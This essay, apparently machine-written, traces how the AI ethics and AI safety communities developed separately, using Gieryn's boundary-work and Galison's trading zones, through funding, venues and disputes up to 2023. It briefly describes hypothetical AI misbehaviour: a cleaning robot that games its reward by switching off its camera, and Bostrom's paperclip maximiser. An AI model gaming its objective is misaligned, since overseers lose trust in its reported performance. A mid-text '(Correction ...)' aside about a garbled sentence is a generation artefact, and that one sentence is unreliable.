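# AI Ethics and AI Safety: Why the Two Communities Separated and What They Share

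## The two communities and the concepts for studying their separation

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) have worked since the mid-2010s in two largely separate communities. The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI. Its main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). A typical question is whether a program that screens job applicants rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and who is accountable if it does. The AI safety community studies misuse, the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems, and alignment, which means making a system act on intended goals or values (whose goals and values is disputed). Its members publish at general machine-learning conferences,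 in preprints and company reports, and on web forums such as the Alignment Forum. They typically ask how developers could tell whether a system that behaves well in tests will behave the same way once it can do serious damage.

Both labels are rough, and a statement about what "the safety community" or "the ethics community" believes will usually be false of a good number of its members. Some people belong to both communities, and AIES publishes work on alignment as well as bias. Many safety researchers came to the subject through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or through worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others expect trouble within a few years or find the engineering problem interesting, and need no view about the far future. AI ethics is much wider than the fairness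 metrics (numerical comparisons of how a system treats different groups of people) that outsiders tend to associate with it. Its researchers also write about surveillance, the pay of workers who label data, the energy that data centres use and the power of the companies that own them.

The two communities mostly study the same systems. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them, that a computer has fitted to data, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote. The *training objective* is the quantity that this fitting is meant to raise or lower, such as how accurately the model predicts the next word of a text. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *RLHF*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer.

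The two communities had separate founders and funders, which accounts for part of the split. Two concepts from the sociology and history of science are useful for studying the rest. Boundary-work describes how scientists keep rivals out, and the trading zone describes how groups that disagree still work together.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability: a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) instead asked how people draw the line in practice, where jobs and money depend on it. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, all without an agreed criterion. Gieryn argued that scientists draw the line by describing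 themselves. In boundary-work, they attribute selected characteristics to science (its methods, values, practitioners and organisation of work) in order to build a social boundary between science and some other activity.

Scientists describe science differently depending on the rival they face. John Tyndall, who lectured for the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public money and authority for science, and the clergy and the engineers were both obstacles. He presented science as empirical and practically useful when arguing against the clergy, and as theoretical and pure, valuable in the way that Homer's *Iliad* is, when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, because science really is all of these things and a speaker can do boundary-work sincerely. Tensions within science make the different descriptions possible, and professional interests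 guide which one a speaker chooses.

Tyndall's goal was expansion, meaning authority over questions that other professions treated as theirs. Scientists also use boundary-work to protect their autonomy, by blaming outsiders for unwelcome consequences. Gieryn's example is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, written when the Reagan administration wanted tighter control of scientific communication that might help the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from its technological uses and attributed the leaks to sources such as equipment sales and espionage. Yet when it argued for funding, it stressed how much technology depends on basic research. The remaining goal is monopolization, which later writers usually call expulsion. A group keeps authority and resources for itself by redefining rivals within the field as outsiders, with labels such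 as "pseudo" or "amateur".

The example of expulsion comes from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty and that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. George Combe, their most prominent Scottish recruit, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. Combe and his critics each described science in a way that included their own side. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that his religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he relied on popular opinion because the experts were against him. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments on Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He told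 his audiences to observe nature for themselves and compared himself to Galileo, whom experts had also rejected.

The anatomists' view prevailed, which limited phrenologists' access to scientific and educational institutions. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts refused phrenologists its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section. Gieryn notes that physiological psychologists adopted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but did not accept Combe as one of them.

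Phrenology was wrong, even though the anatomists also had professional reasons to exclude it. Evidence that a group gains by dismissing a rival is not evidence for or against the rival's claims. The same is true when an AI researcher calls another camp's work unscientific or a distraction.

Gieryn developed the concept of boundary-work to study how scientists distinguish science from non-science, so it may not fit a division between two groups of AI researchers. He expected the same style of argument in disputes between disciplines, specialties and theoretical orientations within science, though he supported this with little more than a remark from a history of biochemistry. The extension still seems reasonable, since Combe, the phrenologist in one of his cases, also claimed to be a scientist.

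*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The extension seems reasonable, since Combe too claimed to be a scientist among scientists.")*

### Trading zones

Twentieth-century physicists divide into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, with separate journals and conferences and often separate training. They may disagree about what exists and what counts as proof of it. Yet these groups clearly manage to communicate, which is hard to explain if, as Thomas Kuhn held, a revolution in theory leaves scientists on either side of it in different conceptual worlds. *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), draws an explanation from anthropologists' studies of trade. Two groups can agree on the rules of an exchange while giving the goods quite different meanings. Some peasants in Colombia's Cauca valley hid a banknote in the hand during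 a child's baptism, believing that the note received the baptism and would later return to its owner with other notes. The landowner whose shop took the note in payment saw it as ordinary money, and the sale went through. A trading zone is the setting, partly a place and partly a set of symbols, in which groups coordinate locally in this way without agreeing on the wider picture.

The main example is radar. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began work in late 1940 and employed 3,900 people by the end of the war. Its engineers and physicists sat side by side and faced a problem that neither profession could solve alone. Microwaves have wavelengths about as long as ordinary electrical components, so energy radiates away and the engineers' usual circuit calculations fail. Physicists could start from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism,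 but then they had to solve a hard mathematical problem for each new component.

The theorist Julian Schwinger solved the problem with an old engineering technique, the equivalent circuit. This meant treating a complicated component as a black box, working out from the physics how its output depends on its input, and then writing down a simple imaginary circuit with the same input and output. Engineers could put that circuit into their standard algebra and ignore the field theory behind it. Galison argues that this was not translation, because neither profession had used these microwave circuits before. The exchange also changed the theorists. Schwinger later credited his radar work with helping him reformulate quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, by isolating the details that an experiment does not probe.

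Galison took from linguistics a scale for how far such contact has gone. A jargon is a small stock of terms for one purpose. A pidgin is a contact language built from parts of at least two languages, with a reduced vocabulary and grammar and no native speakers. A creole is the fuller language that develops when children grow up speaking a pidgin and need it for every part of life. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook of quantum field theory. The volume for experimenters gave rules for calculating how particles interact but left out most of the proofs, and Galison reads it as an attempt at a stable pidgin. He counts microwave electronics as a creole because, after the war, students could learn it as a subject of its own, separate from both field theory and traditional radio engineering. He also suggested, while calling the idea speculative,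 that a pidgin lasts longer when three or more groups share it, since no single group can then absorb it.

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) answers the objection that the word "trade" can suggest a free bargain between equals. He returns to the example of radar, where physicists and engineers traded even though the physicists controlled the programme and had far more prestige, and war pushed both sides into the exchange. He suspects that the physicists contributed most of the terms and the engineers the methods of calculation, a detail that is lost when the exchange is just called "collaboration".

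A trading zone can also be very small. Around 1990 two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer to count the curves of a certain type in a geometrical space and got 2,682,549,425. String theorists, using methods the mathematicians could not understand, got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, and their corrected answer matched the string theorists' number. In Galison's telling, that number was briefly all the two groups shared, but it was enough for each to see that the other had something worth having. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

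### Shared objects and go-betweens

Groups can also coordinate without building a common language. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, the heiress who founded it and paid for it, wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. The university wanted prestige, and the backwoods trappers wanted money. All of them dealt with the same animals and the same terrain. Star and Griesemer call such things boundary objects: each group can adapt them to its own needs, yet they keep enough of a common identity for everyone to recognise them. (The phrase "AI safety" may be one.)

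Besides loose objects, the cooperation needed exact rules for collecting and labelling, which Grinnell set because a specimen without a record of its habitat was of little use to him. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. Trappers did not need to care about evolution, but they did need to deliver the skull intact. Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus, though they admit that their account favours the director and the patron over the trappers and amateur collectors.

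Sometimes a person connects two communities. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to discuss their research fluently, although he could not run their experiments or do their mathematics. He and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013) report in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* that questioners in an online test, asked to pick the real physicist, chose Collins slightly more often than the physicist.

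The same chapter describes social scientists working in laboratories. When the political scientist Shannon Conley joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver, its members thought she was an ethics expert who had come to look for damaging information. She learned to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction well enough to teach a student in another laboratory. A postdoctoral researcher learned some sociology from her and encouraged her to lead a laboratory meeting on responsible innovation. Conley co-wrote the chapter, so she is describing her own success. Michael Gorman, who worked with materials scientists in a similar way, never took a test like Collins's, and Gorman and colleagues judge that his expertise was well below Collins's.

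Collins, Evans and Gorman also sorted trading zones by whether the parties cooperate freely or under coercion and whether their cultures merge or stay distinct. This gives four types, and the path from pidgin to creole is the one in which free exchange ends in a merged culture. The Berkeley museum looks like free exchange between groups that stayed distinct. Under coercion, a stronger group may replace the other's culture with its own, or may impose terms on a group that otherwise keeps its culture. A collaboration can move from one type to another over time. If a law or an employer made the two AI communities work together, that could still be a trading zone, even if neither had wanted it and neither changed its views.

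### What would count as evidence

Separate conferences are weak evidence of hostility, since physics also has them and its theorists and experimenters exchange ideas constantly. A speaker is doing boundary-work when they deny rivals a name, standing or resources, for instance by saying that the rivals' work is not really science, or that they should have no place on a programme or no share of a budget. Ordinary criticism is not boundary-work. Hamilton's measurements of the cerebellum addressed a question of fact, but his challenge to Combe to produce a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology was about who gets to judge. In real disputes, the same paragraph often contains both criticism and boundary-work, and readers will sometimes disagree about which is which.

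A trading zone is evident when two communities exchange goods under local rules that both can apply. The goods might be a dataset, a testing method or a single number, and the rules let each side check that it received what it agreed to. A shared word or a joint panel is not enough, and neither is borrowing, since psychologists could use Gall's ideas without dealing with Combe at all. Joint papers are better evidence, particularly where each side contributed something the other lacked. An absence of trade is harder to interpret. One group may have shut the other out, or neither may have anything the other needs, and a count of joint papers cannot distinguish these cases.

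## How separate founders, funders and venues produced two fields

Well before the disputes of the 2020s, the two communities had different founders and funders and published in different places. Most of their members probably had little reason to meet, so the communities stayed apart at first even without a quarrel.

### From thought experiments to machine learning

The fear that machines might escape human control is far older than the AI safety community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. Organisations devoted to the problem came forty years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, initially to speed up the development of superhuman AI. He soon concluded that such a system would probably be disastrous unless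 someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute changed its purpose. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Private donors funded MIRI, while FHI, as part of a university, could also apply for academic grants.

Both institutes worked mostly by argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any hostility toward people, it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including what people need to live. The example shows how a harmless-sounding goal could end in extinction, but not how likely that is, and it gave machine-learning researchers no obvious experiment to run.

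The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, brought this circle together with mainstream AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the meeting a landmark. The signatories of an open letter published that month asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such work. Much of the money went to university scientists, so a computer scientist with no connection to MIRI could now get a grant for safety research.

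In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a research agenda that made it much clearer what such a person might work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an office cleaning robot as their running example. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera (reward hacking). Second, the objective may be right but impractical to check often, since the robot cannot ask the whole office about every object it is about to throw away (the problem of scalable oversight). Third, learning can go wrong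 even with a good objective. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues kept some distance from the people who had made the subject famous. They wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so can lead to needless speculation. They put FHI and MIRI under the heading "futurist community", described MIRI's research as more philosophical, and called their own an empirical study of practical problems. This somewhat resembles Gieryn's account of Tyndall, who chose the contrast that suited his audience. If this is boundary-work at all, it is very mild, because they also cited both institutes and credited MIRI with studying some of the same problems.

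Later writers have mostly stressed the continuity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents the agenda as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns in technical form. But the technical form left out a good deal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and that much of the thinking on it was still informal. Worry about extinction had drawn people into the field, but computer scientists seem to have been willing to consider their papers partly because the papers did not mention it.

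The agenda also attributed every failure to the system's design. The AI ethics community had started from real cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched a real case to each of three problems from the agenda and looked for what the agenda had missed.

### From discrimination law and journalism to FAccT

Awareness of bias in data-driven systems grew from the mid-2000s, first among data-mining researchers, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). Lawyers added that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. In 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), alongside a large machine-learning conference.

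In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS that became the subject's best-known case. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. ProPublica's reporters compared its scores for defendants in a Florida county with what those defendants did over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that the scores were fair by another definition, because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect predictor cannot in general satisfy both definitions when groups reoffend at different rates. ProPublica also published its data, so anyone with a new fairness method could try it on a real and notorious example.

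The workshop grew into a conference, first held in New York in February 2018 as FAT* and later renamed FAccT. The programme included *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. Three months earlier, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker had launched the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. AIES also first met in February 2018, in New Orleans.

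The AI ethics community thus had peer-reviewed conferences by 2018. The AI safety community still had none of its own in 2021. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) found that the community's members met at workshops within larger conferences and at talks hosted by laboratories. AIES accepted papers on alignment, but it was not the safety community's own conference in the way that FAccT was for fairness researchers.

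### How each community trained people and judged work

Most newcomers to AI ethics entered through a university department, often computer science but also law or the social sciences, while newcomers to AI safety could enter without one. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), an ethnographic study in the journal *First Monday*, gives the most detailed account of how they did so. It covers web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the team began by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to see who did safety work.

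Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate how recruiting and research reinforce each other with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, and decides to make a career of reducing risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends free time reading safety research on the same forums. In the podcast, Ahmed added that recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and to have read the same few books.

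Much of the research on the forums had no peer review. People felt the problem was urgent and built quickly on one another's posts. Speed and independence presumably attracted them. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a count of publications up to 2019, warned that scattering work across preprints, blogs and comment threads makes ideas harder to share and easier to reinvent. It also noted that MIRI had decided to withhold most of its research for security reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, people on the forums escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

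The study by Ahmed and colleagues is limited as evidence for the years before 2019, because they began it in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was making the safety community unusually rich. The study also had ties to the AI ethics community. Ahmed had earlier worked at AI Now, and Jenna Burrell, an editor of the journal's special issue, placed herself in that community in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), where she also said that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. None of this makes the study's description of safety researchers wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research conduct for the safety field, accepts that the field has close networks, shared jargon and a reliance on reputation. But many academic specialties would fit that description, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not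 to study the AI ethics community, so they cannot show that safety researchers were the more insular group. When someone posted the abstract on LessWrong, a forum many safety researchers use, it drew three comments, none of which discussed the findings.

The nearest counterpart for AI ethics is a study by insiders, *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022). It sorted the 224 papers that the FAccT conference published from 2018 to 2021 by topic, mapped the citations around them, and surveyed the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. The coders classed 17% as dealing with long-term impact, but the most common subject in that category was trust and disinformation, which is not what a longtermist would expect the label to mean.

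FAccT papers used first-hand evidence less often than the conference's reputation for real cases might suggest. Only 23 of the papers used data their authors had collected. Of the 75 that used an existing dataset, about one in six used COMPAS and slightly more used Adult Income, a table of US census records. Laufer and colleagues also found that work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools and industry standards and contained little on regulation.

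Laufer and colleagues' most telling result on the separation is their citation map. They took FAccT papers and everything that cited or was cited by them, and used an algorithm to find clusters. The ten largest include explainability, privacy and security, recommender systems, and bias in computer vision, but none is on alignment. The citation data were incomplete and a small cluster could have fallen outside the top ten, but a steady exchange with safety research should have left some trace among the largest clusters. Safety was one of the further values that survey respondents suggested FAccT take up.

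That survey went to 918 people and 60 replied, so its percentages are rough. Two thirds of those who described their politics chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference nearly four for exposing members to other disciplines, but only about three for the effect of that mixture on peer review. A sociologist and a computer scientist reviewing the same paper may well disagree about what would prove its point, and FAccT had to settle such disagreements in public, paper by paper. On the safety forums, most people came from mathematical subjects, so they could go longer without asking what counts as proof.

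Some of the difference remains. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical focus tended to value research on human participants less than the others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. The survey divided people by method, though, and both communities include technical researchers.

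### Who paid

Effective altruism, a movement that asks how to do the most good with limited money and time, supplied much of the AI safety community's funding. The movement's largest AI safety funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and promised $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The AI ethics community also had wealthy donors. In January 2017, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and others announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with centres at MIT and Harvard as its main partners.

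We can conclude very little from adding up these figures. OpenAI mainly built AI systems, so counting its whole grant as safety money would overstate safety funding. The Berkeley grant and the ethics fund are more comparable because both supported university research. The ethics fund was several times larger, but it covered governance broadly and paid for more than one centre. The figures also omit the salaries of people such as law professors who write about discrimination and Google engineers who work on reward hacking, and salaries may be the largest item on both sides. Ahmed spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars in the philanthropies around AI safety, but she was describing the 2020s, so her figure shouldn't be applied to earlier years.

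The more important difference before 2019 was probably how the money was organised. A few donors with similar beliefs could pay for every stage of a safety career, from campus groups and career advisers to research institutes, while ethics funding came from many sources with no common plan. Jacob Metcalf, the other editor of the *First Monday* issue, complained on Hendrix's podcast that practically minded AI research lacked the money, attention and coherence of the other camp. He is partisan, but his remark fits the institutional record.

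People who took the money did not always share the beliefs behind it. Ahmed mentioned computer science professors who took Future Fund grants to get out of a semester's teaching and never asked about the ideas behind the grants. She meant this as a warning about influence, but it also suggests that some of the influence was shallow.

Large technology companies paid people in both communities. Several researchers behind *Concrete Problems* worked at Google, Gebru and Crawford were at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* appeared, and Whittaker was still at Google when she helped launch AI Now. Some FAccT members who answered the survey thought the conference was too close to industry.

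### Did one field split in two?

Some people at the time saw a single field, which is some reason to describe this history as a split. *Activism by the AI Community* lists the Berkeley centre and AI Now together as achievements of one "AI community". Juric and colleagues counted fairness as a branch of technical AI safety, and AI ethics as another subfield. But their searches caught so much general computing research that the top journal for technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*. They measured a set of keywords, which need not correspond to any group of people who read one another's work.

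The chronology suggests that the two fields began separately rather than splitting from one. MIRI and FHI were working years before the first FAT/ML workshop, on a different problem and with different people, and the workshop's founders drew on data mining and law. Dean and colleagues write that the fields "lack a common origin", and Andrus and colleagues trace safety to a fear of extinction and fairness to a fear of inequality. The two papers share four authors, so they are closer to one opinion than two. Both groups reached the big machine-learning conferences in the mid-2010s, which could look like a common beginning.

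The two communities had contact in those years, most of it polite. The research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter covered jobs, privacy and autonomous weapons as well as the control of advanced systems. *Concrete Problems* declared strong support for work on privacy and fairness but set both aside. Near the end, it returned to them in a list of related problems, gave fairness one line, and predicted a "fruitful intersection" with its own topics. One experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed was already close to such an intersection. They suggested building a speech recogniser that can detect when its output is uncertain, and testing it on noisy and accented speech, where existing systems did badly and were overconfident. The paper treated an accent as a change in the data, much like background noise, whereas a fairness researcher would have asked whose accents the system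 failed on.

A second Future of Life Institute conference, in January 2017, produced the 23 Asilomar principles, which several thousand AI researchers signed. The principles cover privacy and shared prosperity as well as value alignment and self-improving systems. None mentions discrimination, although *Machine Bias* had been published eight months earlier. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up in September 2016, brought in FHI as well as civil-rights and digital-rights groups. It listed safety-critical AI and fair, transparent and accountable AI as separate themes, so an organisation could join and still work mainly with its own community.

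None of these arrangements was much of a trading zone in Galison's sense. People signed the same text or joined the same body, but neither side had to produce anything the other could check and use. The speech experiment might have been a start if someone from each side had worked on it.

In a *New York Times* essay of June 2016, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from systems that were already making inequality worse. She also wrote that the loudest people in that debate were affluent white men, who perhaps had little else to fear from AI. Her complaint about distraction concerns priorities and could be answered with evidence, but her remark about who was worrying is closer to boundary-work, because it bears on whether those people deserve to be heard. Her essay appeared in the same week as *Concrete Problems*, which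 also treated extreme scenarios as a poor place to start, though for its own reasons.

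## How public disputes hardened the boundary

Relations between the two communities were mostly polite until about 2020 but were much worse three years later. The first dispute that soured them was between Google and its own ethics researchers, and nobody took part on behalf of the AI safety community.

### Google, "Stochastic Parrots" and DAIR

In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI group. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, with the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues. The title expresses the view that such a model strings likely words together without reference to their meaning. Much of the paper concerns training data. Developers took text from sites such as Reddit, where 67% of users were men according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), and the models picked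 up the prejudices in it. Filtering out offensive words does not solve the problem, because it also removes passages in which gay people use those words playfully about themselves.

Gebru and Google disagree about what happened next. By her account, the paper had passed the company's usual approval process when managers told her to remove the names of Google employees from it. She offered to remove hers if Google revealed who had criticised the paper and made its review process more open, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She then emailed women colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices", and learned the next day that she had lost her job. Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, acknowledged that the paper raised valid concerns but said it "ignored too much relevant research". In 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her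 departure.

Gieryn's concept of boundary-work only partly fits Gebru's exit, because he wrote about persuasion, which was a small part of this episode. Of his three forms (expansion, protection of autonomy and expulsion), her exit looks most like expulsion. Dean's remark suggests that her paper fell short as science, and Google had a commercial interest in that judgement because it already used language models in its search engine. But Dean did not deny that Gebru was a scientist, and Google could close her account without arguing about what science is.

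A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations, so that she could choose her research questions without a technology company's approval. She protected her autonomy in an unusual way, by starting a new institution rather than by blaming outsiders as the American scientists in Gieryn's example did.

The affair became a grievance against the safety community only later. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google until 2023, had made no public comment on it. He told Rolling Stone India that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and that colleagues he trusted held conflicting views. When he left and began warning about AI, the *New York Times* put him on its front page. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) records the resulting complaint that companies punished people for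 raising concerns about algorithmic harm, and that some of the same companies now invest in safety, or at least voice support for it.

### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. His Future Fund, which had paid for a good deal of safety research, closed at once. Before the year ended, Gebru published the essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* in *Wired*. In *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, described the twelve months after the collapse as a "no good, very bad year" for effective altruism.

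The critics attacked the moral standing of the safety community's donors and of the people who took their money. An essay in Prospect magazine linked the fraud to effective altruism's teaching that a person may do the most good by getting rich and giving the money away. It also repeated a warning to distrust any philosophy that encourages the rich to get richer. William MacAskill, the philosopher most associated with longtermism, replied that effective altruists should reject the idea that a good end justifies such means.

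This was an attempt at expulsion on moral grounds. It fits Gieryn's account because boundary-work can concern a group's values as well as its methods. Bankman-Fried's fraud reflects on the judgement of a community that had celebrated him, but it has no bearing on whether reward hacking is a real problem.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, and the institute began to verify new ones. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which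 gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The institute cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of the letter, and the researchers who wrote it objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". She also said that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Her first point is an ordinary criticism that the institute could have answered with a definition. Her second is closer to boundary-work because it concerns who is in a position to set priorities.

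Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major then issued a joint statement. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic images, and pointed out that they had proposed this themselves in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They called the institute longtermist and associated it with a future of enhanced posthumans colonising space. In the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

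The letter was an attempt at expansion, since the institute claimed a say in what companies may train. The reply is harder to classify. Protection of autonomy is the closest of Gieryn's three forms, but none of them really describes turning down recognition. Edinburgh's anatomists refused Combe the recognition he wanted, whereas here the institute offered the ethics researchers recognition by citing their work, and they turned it down because they did not want to lend that work to a cause they disliked.

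*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* presents broad support for the moratorium as a sign of what the communities share. That seems too generous, because four of the best-known researchers in AI ethics rejected the letter within days. But not all of the letter's supporters were longtermists. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) explained his concern partly in terms of democracy and human rights.

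Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, answered the critics in April with *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), which compares superintelligence to an approaching asteroid. He lists other harms, from discrimination to mass surveillance, and supports more work on all of them. But he writes that if superintelligence causes human extinction, "all other risks will stop mattering". That conditional claim is hard to dispute, though it leaves open how likely extinction is. Still, it must have sounded like a ranking of harms to someone who had spent years working on wrongful arrests.

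On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the second document, a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and, this time, heads of leading companies such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a remark that Columbia Journalism Review reprinted, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, and that the signatories did not agree on one anyway.

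This too was expansion, since the signatories put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, subjects on which governments keep standing experts and spend heavily. They excluded nobody, but they did not mention discrimination, and the response was quick. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same month, the Center for AI Safety gave a more conciliatory answer than most, publishing a list of existing policy proposals that it thought would reduce both present and future harms.

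Hinton's answer was less conciliatory. On CNN he had said that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. When Rolling Stone India asked whether he stood by this, he said that replacement by a superior digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Hinton was comparing the size of two dangers and did not deny here that Gebru's work is science. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, responded that people who held his view were wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so saw their biggest problem as whether AI might set off a nuclear weapon.

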